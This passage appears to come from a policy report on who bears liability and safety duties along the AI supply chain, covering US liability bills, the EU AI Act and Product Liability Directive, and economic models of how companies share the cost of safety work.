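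The shares of responsibility matter most when one of the companies can't pay. Suppose a court awards a family $2 million and finds a toy company 75% responsible and a model maker 25%, but the toy company is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the family gets $500,000. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full $2 million from the model maker.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model state bill that would authorize joint and several liability for companies along the supply chain. It would treat the developer of a frontier model as the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered the model. A second bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability and void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's losses. Without that ban,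 a powerful supplier that lost in court could use its contract to make a small customer pay the damages.

In November 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a set of federal safety requirements for frontier AI. A later discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That description fits the attack on Hugging Face very well, but it fits Sewell's case less clearly because he used the app and might not count as a third party. The final wording would also have to specify who is liable when another company has changed the model.

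Two other proposals overlap with this one. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want both operators and developers of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking.

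The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), introduced in February, would instead protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that met those conditions could avoid paying damages for critical harms caused by its carelessness.

### The case for sparing suppliers

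Courts had good reasons to protect component makers. The Supreme Court of Tennessee quoted an earlier ruling that liability for the whole machine would force suppliers to hire design experts to scrutinize systems they had no role in developing. A general model goes into far more kinds of product than a metal press does, so under such liability its maker would need to understand children's toys, mortgage lending and hospital care well enough to check the decisions of companies that specialize in them.

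Suppliers might also stop selling. Many of the cases the Tennessee court cited were against the chemical company Du Pont, whose Teflon another company had used in jaw implants. Du Pont won case after case, but it and other suppliers still cut back their sales to implant makers. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect suppliers of implant materials. A model maker that feared similar lawsuits could turn away hospitals, or accept only customers rich enough to cover its losses.

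It would be good if hosts turned away some customers, and Google's terms already forbid developers from using its models in products for children. But a toy maker that a hosted service turns away can download an open-weight model instead. Placing liability mainly on hosts could therefore push the most careless customers toward the models with the least supervision.

The comparison with Du Pont is limited because Du Pont could not watch its Teflon inside a patient's jaw. The host of a model processes every conversation and can often tell from the customer's instructions what the product is. It can also ask new customers whether they are building something for children, without having to foresee every use. A host can therefore check on customers much more easily than the makers of presses and plastics could, unless it has promised not to look at their data. Makers of open-weight models cannot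 see how their models are used, so they have a better claim to the old protection.

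## How European law divides duties along the chain

The European Union has passed two laws on responsibility along the chain, while American courts and legislators have yet to settle how far up it reaches. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out what companies must do before anything goes wrong. The revised Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate people injured by products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

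### Three roles

The AI Act distinguishes three roles, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The provider of a general-purpose model develops the model and puts it on the market. The provider of an AI system builds a product for a particular purpose, often on someone else's model. The deployer uses that product in its own work. Suppose a software company builds an assistant on a large company's model and sells it to a bank, which uses it to judge loan applications. The software company is the provider of the system, and the bank is the deployer. An airline whose own staff built its chatbot would be both the system's provider and its deployer.

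Most of the Act's demands apply only to high-risk systems, which include those that judge whether people can repay a loan. The software company must therefore identify the assistant's risks, check its training data, test its accuracy, write instructions for the bank and keep monitoring the product after the sale. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets the Act's requirements. The bank's duties are lighter. It must follow the instructions, keep the assistant's logs, assign trained people to oversee it and tell loan applicants that it is in use.

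If the assistant fails seriously, the bank must tell the software company and the authorities. The law requires companies to pass information about the model down the chain, but no article expressly requires the software company to tell the model's maker about the failure, so the maker hears of it only if the companies arrange this themselves.

An airline's refund chatbot is not on the Act's high-risk list. Its provider must make sure passengers know they are dealing with AI, but the Act does not require anyone to test whether the chatbot gets the refund rules right.

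How the industry is divided also affects who supervises it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the European Commission's AI Office sole authority over a system if the same company or group made both the system and its model, with some exceptions. If the software company builds on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority usually supervises the assistant. An integrated company therefore deals mostly with one regulator that can see both layers, while the regulators of a modular chain have to share information with each other, as the companies do.

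### What the model maker has to hand over

A model maker has to write two sets of documents, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. One is for the AI Office, on request. The other is for companies that want to build on the model, and the maker has to offer it without waiting for them to ask. It covers:

- the tasks the model is for and the uses its maker accepts
- the model's architecture, size, and formats for input and output
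- the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to build it into a product
- the kind of data the maker used for training and testing, where it came from and how the maker selected it

The maker must keep both sets up to date, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most advanced models have further duties because the Act treats those models as a possible "systemic risk". They must test their models against attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

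A model's maker must include evaluation results in its documents for the AI Office, but the list of what it must give customers does not include them. Customers have a right to documents that let them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, so a maker that concealed a serious known weakness would probably break the law. But the list does not expressly entitle a software company to the original model's refusal rates or the test questions behind them.

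Article 25(4) requires a company that builds a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could cover test questions and scores. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. For a large company, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

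Free and open-source models fit awkwardly into this scheme. If the license, the parameters and other information about a model are truly open, its maker does not have to write either set of documents unless the model poses a systemic risk. But the duty to make a written agreement exempts only other free and open-source tools, not general-purpose models. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may never learn that a software company has put it into a loan assistant, so it is hard to see how the two would sign an agreement.

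### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. A modification is substantial if it was not planned for in the original conformity assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose.

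Suppose the bank fine-tunes the loan assistant on its own past decisions, a change the software company never planned for. If the change affects accuracy or fairness, the bank replaces the software company as the provider of that version and takes on the provider's duties. This puts the duties on the company that made the change and can compare the system before and after it.

If the software company instead planned from the start to retrain the assistant every month, and described this in its documents, the retraining is not a substantial modification. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuned models, points out that the provider must declare the system's accuracy, but the Act does not prescribe how to measure it, and a test of March's version does not describe April's. The paper proposes treating the declared accuracy as a property of the whole training recipe. The software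 company would then train several versions with the same method and report how much they vary.

The bank needs help to do the software company's job, and the 2026 amendment specifies what help it should get. The original provider must supply enough technical documents to assess compliance, tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", and give it targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

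The exception is fair to a supplier who never meant its product to be used for loan decisions. But it also lets any supplier avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms, and a customer who overlooks that sentence takes on every duty of a provider without a right to the supplier's help. The Commission has been stricter on a related question. Gardhouse and colleagues report that its draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes such uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. A court could read "clearly specified" as strictly, but none has yet had to interpret the phrase.

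CERRE, a Brussels research center on regulation, reported in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) that the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the chain.

### Which duties apply now

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, copyright policy and training summary | Makers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; by 2 August 2027 for models already on the market then |
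| Risk assessment, incident reports and security | Makers of models with systemic risk | The same dates |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Providers of systems such as chatbots | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as judging loans | Providers, deployers and their suppliers | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The same companies | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

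The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that would check compliance. The delay also covers Article 25, which contains the duties to cooperate and to make written agreements. For now, each model maker has to document its own product, but the rules that would make companies work together on a high-risk product will not apply for another year.

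Even after the new date, a high-risk system that was already on the market has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If the software company sells its first loan assistant in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other banks for years without complying. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

Enforcement has begun with model makers, at the top of the chain. The AI Office gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

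### The one-third rule

The rule on substantial modification covers high-risk systems. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines with a separate test for companies that modify a general-purpose model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

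A standard estimate of the computing power for training, in basic arithmetic operations, is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. Take a model with 8 billion parameters whose maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³.

A bank fine-tunes this model on 5,000 letters of 400 tokens each, in three passes. That makes 6 million tokens and about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly one part in 830,000 of the threshold. Since *N* is the same in both calculations, the bank would cross the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the maker did, or 5 trillion. At three passes each, that is 4.2 billion letters.

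If a company doesn't know how much computing power the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a replacement threshold. This is a third of the figure at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose, or 3.3 × 10²². For a model with systemic risk, it is 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the example, the replacement is about a seventh of the true threshold. A customer can therefore become a provider more easily when the maker keeps its figures secret, though the bank would still be below the threshold by a factor of more than 100,000.

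The rule lets a company work out its duties before it starts training, and it spares thousands of small businesses paperwork for changes that hardly affect what a model can do. The Commission wanted to identify significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and large amounts of further training are a reasonable sign of those. The Commission expected few companies to reach the threshold at first.

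Computing power is a poor guide to whether a model still behaves safely, though, since fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can undo most of a model's refusals. A company can also change how a model behaves without training it, by changing its instructions, connecting it to a payment system or letting it work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the Act's thresholds don't count the computing power a model uses when it runs. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list using more computing power at that stage as one of four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model that is already trained.

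*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort changes by kind instead. Written instructions, connections to a document store and minor fine-tuning would count as insubstantial. Heavier fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and removing safeguards would count as substantial. This matches the risk more closely, but someone still has to decide which fine-tuning is minor, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples would surely look minor to most people.

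A better trigger for new duties would be how much the change alters the model's behavior, so that a large loss of safety would count however little computing the change took. For training methods like those it studied, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* found that a full outside audit takes minutes to hours of computing, so the auditor's access to the model matters more than computing time. It would be harder to agree on the questions and write good ones for each business.

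Lowering the threshold would have a limited effect, because a company that crosses it mostly has to document its change and the new training data, unless the original model posed a systemic risk. The company could file accurate documents about a model that no longer refuses to help with fraud.

Below the threshold, the original maker may keep the duties for a model that someone else modified. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, infers this from the guidelines' silence, with an exception if the customer markets the modified model under its own name. The maker of an open-weight model cannot document thousands of changes it doesn't know about, so in practice the duty would often go unmet. The provider of a high-risk system that uses the modified model will still have to test the whole product, but if the model is used in a refund chatbot or a coding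 agent, the Act may give nobody a duty to check what the fine-tuning did.

### When someone is hurt

The Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies whether or not a product is high-risk. It replaces a 1985 law, and each EU country must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person only has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

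The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. This applies whether the software is installed on a device or runs on a remote computer, so hosted and downloaded models both count. A component can also be intangible. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim from the makers of both the component and the product. The component's maker is not liable if the defect came from the finished product's design or from the product maker's instructions.

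A court judges a product by the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the court also considers the product's ability to keep learning or gain new features after its sale. Companies stay responsible for software updates under their control, so a model maker that releases a worse version of a hosted model can't argue that the product had no defect when it was sold.

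Suppose a talking toy bear, on sale in France from 2027, tells a six-year-old how to light a match, and the child suffers burns. The bear comes from a small company in Singapore and runs on a hosted model from a much larger company. The family's damages are €300,000.

The family has a strong claim against the toy company, since parents are entitled to expect that a bear for young children won't explain matches. It can also claim from the importer, because the toy company is outside the EU. The claim against the model maker depends on why the bear gave the answer. If the toy company's instructions to the model didn't say that the listener was a child, the model maker can argue that the bear's design was defective. If the instructions were clear and the model stopped following them after twenty minutes, the model looks defective.

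If both companies are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the family can collect the full €300,000 from either one, even if the other is bankrupt. No contract between the companies can reduce what the family receives.

Contracts can still decide who ultimately pays. The Directive lets a manufacturer waive its right to recover money from a small company that supplied defective software. Its drafters evidently had in mind a large manufacturer with a small supplier. With foundation models, the supplier is usually the larger company, and its standard terms may put the cost on the toy maker instead.

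The family would have trouble proving any of this alone, because the companies hold the logs and may be the only ones who know which model was running. If the family makes a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Injured people therefore cannot use this last ground for breaches of the AI Act's high-risk rules while those rules are postponed.

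The model maker could argue that the bear only gave bad information, since the Directive covers software but not information as such. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product after it advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A court could treat the bear's advice the same way, though judges have not yet decided the question. It probably should not, because the newspaper carried words somebody else wrote, while the bear's software composed the answer and was supposed to hold it back.

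The result changes if the model was free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which the Directive does not cover. If a volunteer group published the model, the family could claim from the toy company for a defect in it, but not from the group. A company is engaged in a commercial activity if it charges for its software, or supplies it in exchange for personal data that it uses for more than improving security or compatibility. It is less clear whether the Directive covers a large company that gives a model away to help its other business. The AI Act's exemption depends mainly on the license and the published information, so the same model could fall under one law's exception but not the other's.

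Much of the harm described so far would fall outside the Directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It would not cover a refund a chatbot wrongly promised, a biased loan decision, or a car rental business's bookings.

### The dispute over matching duties to roles

Software companies broadly support dividing duties by role. BSA, a software industry trade association, argues in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* that a company's responsibilities should fit its position and the information it has. Developers would answer for how they built a model, integrators for the changes they made to it, and deployers for how they use it. BSA compares this to privacy law, which distinguishes companies that decide how to use personal data from those that only process it on their behalf.

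Dividing duties along the chain protects small companies as well as large ones. Giving a company duties it can't carry out produces little besides paperwork. A bank, for example, shouldn't have to answer for training data it has never seen, and a model maker can't observe every loan interview.

Since 2 December, a 2026 amendment to the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with different duties for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the rule if it designs a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only if it sets out to make such images. Each company is responsible for something it controls, and the provider can't avoid its duty by telling customers not to misuse the system.

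Critics object that the law can give a small company duties because of its role, even if the company doesn't receive the knowledge it needs to fulfil them. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, observe that the companies that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, yet work closest to where harm occurs. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI as the main responsible party, but would have regulators also hold developers and integrators to account for what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that software companies in the United States have sometimes shifted the job of managing risk onto users who had little practical control over it.

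Both sides, including BSA, accept that each company in the chain usually can't see directly what the others do. If each company is responsible only for what it knows about, nobody is responsible for a fault that arises between two parts. BSA considers the deployer best placed to judge real-world factors that may affect performance. A large bank may be able to do that, but a car rental business could not have worked out how a coding agent, a forgotten token and a cloud company's delete command would interact.

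The critics have the better argument about information, and the AI Act partly reflects it. The Act divides duties by role but also requires companies to help one another. Whether that is enough will depend on agreements between companies of very different sizes. A forty-person software company can ask a model maker for its test questions, the original scores and notice of every new version. From December 2027, the threat of a fine will give the model maker a reason to agree, but the model maker could instead decide that such a small customer isn't worth the trouble and forbid high-risk uses altogether.

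## Economic models of who pays for safety

The law can give each company in a chain a duty, but how much a company spends on safety also depends on how much it earns from that spending. If a safer chatbot brings an airline more bookings, the airline, its chatbot supplier and the model's maker may all share the gain, whichever of them did the work. Economists studied this kind of sharing long before AI, and two recent papers extend that work to foundation models. The papers reach different conclusions about whether a weak safety rule can make products less safe.

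### Why companies that share a reward do too little

Suppose a model maker could spend $60,000 on extra tests that would raise a chatbot's revenue by $100,000. If the maker receives only half the revenue, it would spend $60,000 to gain $50,000, so it skips the tests. The chatbot company makes the same calculation about its own tests and skips them too. If both had run their tests, each would have been $40,000 better off.

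The economist Bengt Holmstrom showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no other way of dividing the money solves this when team members see only the total result, not one another's effort, and share out exactly what the team earns.

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the reasoning in steps. Let *x* be the team's revenue, *a*ᵢ the effort of member *i*, and *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) the cost of that effort. The team as a whole does best when each member works until a little more effort costs as much as it adds to revenue:

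∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ).

But a member who receives *s*ᵢ(*x*) stops when a little more effort costs as much as it adds to that member's own pay:

*s*ᵢ′(*x*) × ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ).

Both equations hold only if *s*ᵢ′(*x*) = 1. Every member would have to receive an extra dollar for each extra dollar the team earns, but the team can't pay the same dollar to two people.

Sudden bonuses and penalties don't solve the problem. Since nobody knows who slacked, a penalty has to apply to everyone and be large enough to deter each member. In a team of two, total pay would have to fall by about twice as much as revenue, which is impossible if the team shares out exactly what it earns.

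A contract can give each company in a team a reason to do its safety work if some of the team's revenue goes to an outsider. Say two companies earn $100,000 together when both do their safety work, which costs each of them $30,000. A contract pays each company $40,000 if revenue reaches $100,000 and nothing if it falls short. Neither company will skip its work, because it would save at most $30,000 and lose $40,000. The remaining $20,000 goes to the outsider, which UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) calls a "budget-breaker", giving the example of a venture capitalist who assigns rewards and penalties. Holmstrom concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships.

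An AI supply chain has no owner of that kind, although a regulator that collects fines could play a similar part. The outsider would profit from the companies' failure, since it would keep all the revenue if the total came to $90,000. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) found that such contracts don't generally produce the best effort when team members dislike risk. A ten-person chatbot company, for example, would be wary of a contract under which its partner's mistake could cost it a year's income.

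A simpler remedy is to make effort visible. If the airline can check which tests the model maker ran, it can pay for those tests directly. The airline can also put the same questions to two models to learn whether one maker did poor work or the questions were just hard. In Holmstrom's theory, this information is the only benefit of making team members compete.

### Total effort, weakest link and best effort

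Safety work does not always add up as neatly as revenue. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, used the walls of a city to distinguish three cases:

- **Total effort.** The city has one wall, and its strength depends on everybody's work added together. The search for faults in a chatbot is similar, since an hour of testing by any company in the chain can turn up another fault.
- **Weakest link.** The attackers come over the lowest part of the wall. Passengers' personal data is in this position if every company in the chain holds a copy, because a thief has to break into only one of them.
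- **Best effort.** The city has several walls, and only the highest matters. The safeguards around PocketOS's database worked this way.

In an invented example, a failure would cost an airline $800,000 and the model's maker $200,000. A unit of safety work costs the airline $200,000 and the maker, which has better tools, $100,000. After *x* units of work, the chance of failure is e⁻ˣ, so each unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk. Each company stops when a little more work would cost as much as it would save the company in expected losses. The chance of failure it accepts is therefore its cost per unit divided by its loss from a failure, which is 25% for the airline and 50% for the maker.

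With total effort, the airline works until the risk is down to 25%. The maker would have stopped at 50%, so it does nothing. A single owner that bore both losses would have the maker do all the work, until the risk fell to 10% ($100,000 divided by $1 million). The two companies therefore do too little, and the airline does work that should go to the maker. Varian found the same outcome for best effort.

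In the weakest-link case, the least careful company sets the level of risk for all, so the airline gains nothing by being more careful than the maker, and both stop at a risk of 50%. The best level for the two together is now 30%, because both have to pay for every improvement. Longer chains make this case worse, because if companies differ in how much care costs them, each new company may be the one that finds it most expensive.

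The right liability rule also depends on the case. With total effort, a court could make the maker pay for the airline's loss as well as its own. The maker would then have $1 million at stake and would reduce the risk to 10%. This fails in the weakest-link case, because an airline that recovers all its losses has no reason to do its own part. Varian shows that a negligence rule works there. The court sets a standard of care, and a company that falls short of it pays for the other's loss. The same rule can produce the best result in all three cases if the court knows the right standard.

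In a real chain the maker also acts first, and the airline sees what the maker has done before deciding how much to test. Varian found that acting in turn never makes a total-effort system safer and can make it less safe, because whoever goes first can do nothing and leave the work to the next party. In the example the maker does nothing anyway. But if the airline could go first and commit to no testing, it would be better off, and the risk would be 50%.

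### A weak rule that makes a product less safe

A company that acts first can also exploit a rule that binds the company after it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* using a game, an economic model of strategic choices, between a company that makes an AI model and a specialist that adapts it to one kind of work. A regulator announces minimum safety levels, or floors, and the two companies agree how to share the revenue. The maker then brings the AI model to a safety level *g*, and the specialist raises it to a final level *s*. Either company can walk away, but then both earn nothing.

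In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product and care about nothing else. With costs and revenue set to 1 and the revenue split equally, the profits are

maker: *s*/2 − *g*²

specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)².

The squares make each further improvement more expensive than the last.

Without rules, the specialist receives half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds. It adds safety until the marginal cost, 2(*s* − *g*), reaches one half, which happens at 0.25. The maker knows that the specialist will add 0.25 regardless of how much the maker supplies, so it makes the same calculation for its own work and also supplies 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

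Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, because the maker can now supply nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the minimum. The maker saves all its costs, and its profit rises to 0.245. The specialist does all the work for a profit of 0.0049, barely more than it would get by not taking part.

A drop of 0.01 is tiny, but under the same equations a weaker floor can reduce safety more. The maker gains by doing nothing whenever half the floor is more than 0.1875, so any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. A floor of 0.38, for example, lowers safety to 0.38, almost a quarter below its level without rules. The maker ignores any floor under 0.375.

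In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the companies choose how to split the revenue after they learn the rule. The split that maximizes their combined profit gives the maker about 88%. The maker then supplies 0.245 instead of nothing, but final safety is still 0.49. They also proved that, with costs of this shape, some weak floor on the specialist backfires under every split, unless one company takes all the revenue.

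Rules that bind both companies do much better. With floors of 0.5 for the maker and 1 for the specialist, safety rises to 1 and each company earns 0.25, a third more than without rules. In the table, the figures for a floor of 1 on the specialist, a floor on the maker alone and an integrated company are new calculations from the paper's equations, with the equal split kept fixed.

| Arrangement | Maker supplies | Specialist adds | Final safety | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
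|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.4142 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the maker | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the maker and 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| One integrated company | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5000 in total | |

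A strict rule on the specialist alone therefore doesn't backfire, but it leaves the specialist with no profit. The maker does just enough to keep its customer from leaving.

The companies can't reach a safety level of 1 by a simple promise. Once the maker has supplied 0.5, the specialist earns 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, but would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise. The maker would be left with 0.125, and because it can foresee this, it doesn't supply 0.5. A rule makes the promise believable, and Laufer and colleagues think this may help explain why companies sometimes call for regulation. An enforceable contract would also work if the companies could define and measure safety well enough to write one. The regulator needs the same measurements, and the game assumes it has them.

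Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. Again, floors backfired when they were just below the level companies chose without regulation and applied mostly to the specialist. In other examples, regulating only the specialist led the maker to work only on performance. Similarly, a company might sell a very capable general model and leave toy makers to make it suitable for children. The EU is closer to the opposite arrangement for now, because it has postponed its high-risk rules for products but not its rules for model makers.

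### What an integrated company would do

An integrated company would also choose a safety level of 1, and it wouldn't need a rule. Its profit is the whole revenue minus both costs:

*s* − *g*² − (*s* − *g*)².

A single company that does both kinds of work receives the full unit of revenue for each unit of safety. Holmstrom's problem does not arise, because the company does not have to share that revenue. It increases each kind of work until the marginal cost reaches 1, which happens at 0.5 each. Its profit is 0.5, the same as the two separate companies earn together under the best pair of floors.

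The result depends on the merged company keeping both kinds of work. If it closed the specialist's department and did everything in one step, its profit would be *s* − *s*², and it would choose a safety level of 0.50, the same as the two separate companies. In practice, a model maker that buys a medical chatbot company and dismisses its doctors might gain little safety from the merger.

The calculation also assumes that a company acts as a single decision-maker, but OpenAI's teams did not act as one before the attack on Hugging Face. A company that pays its teams from a shared bonus also recreates the sharing problem among them.

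### Bargaining after the model exists

A newer paper reaches a different conclusion about weak rules. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied a game with one model provider and several competing firms that use its model. They could be travel agencies with customer chatbots. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its fee.
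3. Each firm decides how much to add to the model's safety.
4. The firms compete for customers.

The firms pay for accidents. An agency whose chatbot gives wrong advice about cancelling a booking, for example, may lose customers or be fined. The provider pays nothing when this happens, but it can charge more for a safer model.

Both sides invest by collecting examples for safety training. If the provider collects *n* examples and a firm collects *k*, the firm's model is as safe as *k* + *n*ʳ examples of the firm's own would make it. The exponent *r* is between 0 and 1, and measures how well the provider's general data suits the firm's business. The firm's best choice is

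*k* = max(0, *T* − *n*ʳ), where *T* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)).

*T* is the firm's target for the two contributions combined. It rises with *b*, the amount that a lack of safety data adds to the firm's costs, and with *A*, the effect of higher costs on its profit. It falls with *λ*, the price of an example. *β* measures how quickly accidents become rarer as the data grows.

Suppose the target is 1,000 and *r* is 0.5. If the provider collects 10,000 examples, they are worth 100 to the travel agency, which adds 900 of its own to reach the target. If the provider collects 90,000, they are worth 300, and the agency adds 700 to reach the same total.

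A legal minimum of 800 would have no effect here, because the agency already aims higher. A minimum of 1,500 would make the agency add more, and the provider would collect at least as much as before. A rule that binds the provider doesn't lower total safety either. Very strict rules could still lead firms to give up the model, or the provider to leave the market.

In Tsoy's game, competition also pushes firms to invest in safety. A safer agency has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so each firm invests more than would be best for the industry's profits. With five firms offering fairly similar services (*γ* = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and *β* set to 1, the formulas give each firm a target about 53% higher than if the industry coordinated its investments. But more rivals also mean smaller profits, and with ten firms instead of five, each firm's target would be about 19%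 lower.

The provider tends to do too little because it bears the whole cost of its work and receives only part of the benefit. If firms pay by subscription and still add data of their own, the provider collects

*n* = (*mφrλ*/*λ*ₚ)^(1/(1 − *r*))

examples, as long as this is more than its starting level. Here *m* is the number of firms, *λ*ₚ is the provider's price for an example, and *φ* is its bargaining power, or the share of the gain that it wins in negotiations. The best amount for the industry follows from the same formula with *φ* set to 1. If *φ* and *r* are both 0.5, the provider collects only a quarter of that amount. The firms make up the difference, so the shortfall makes safety more expensive without making the products less safe.

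The way the provider charges also affects safety in this game. Selling by the token is convenient, but it makes each extra sale more expensive for the firms, and Tsoy found that the provider earns less and invests less than it would with subscriptions. In the five-firm example, it would collect about 27% less data.

Tsoy finds that if a law moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, investment and profits stay the same, because the provider raises its fees to cover its new costs. This complicates the case for making suppliers pay. New liability, on top of what firms already bear, does increase investment if more data can prevent most of the accidents.

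All this assumes that every company can pay for the harm it causes. A toy company that would go bankrupt after one serious injury ignores the part of the harm it couldn't pay for. If the law moves that liability to a large model maker, the model maker will take that part into account because it can be made to pay.

### Why the two games disagree

Tsoy attributes the backfiring in the earlier game to its simplified costs and to the fact that it does not directly model competition and bargaining. Bargaining alone is enough to explain the disagreement. Laufer and colleagues do let the companies bargain, but only before any company has started work.

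A small change to their game shows this. Keep the same costs and the single specialist, but let the maker do its work first. The two companies then agree on a fixed fee equal to half of what the specialist gains by using the model. The specialist now keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds, so it adds 0.5. Its gain before the fee is *g* + 0.25, and the maker's profit is

(*g* + 0.25)/2 − *g*².

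The maker supplies 0.25, and final safety is 0.75.

Suppose the specialist faces a floor of 0.74, just below the current safety level of 0.75. If the maker supplied nothing, the specialist would have to supply all the safety itself and would gain only 0.74 − 0.74², or about 0.19. The maker's half of that gain would be about 0.10, less than the 0.1875 it earns by supplying 0.25, so it continues to supply 0.25 and safety stays at 0.75. The same holds for every lower floor, while a higher floor leads the maker to supply more.

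In the original game, the maker receives half the revenue even if the specialist has done all the expensive work. After the change, a maker that leaves more work to the specialist has less to bargain over and earns a smaller fee. The change moves the negotiation and replaces the share of revenue with a fixed fee, but leaves the costs and the lack of competition as they were.

Hosted models fit Tsoy's order of events better, since a customer usually sees the price of a model that already exists. Commissioning a custom model in return for a share of future revenue is closer to the game of Laufer and colleagues.

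But the fee can reward the maker's safety work only if the customer can tell how much the maker did. A large bank that tests several models might know, but a small toy company probably doesn't. A maker gains little by spending money on safety work that its customers can't see. Tsoy's more optimistic result is therefore most convincing for large, expert customers. Small ones may get too little safety from their suppliers even where there is no weak rule to exploit.

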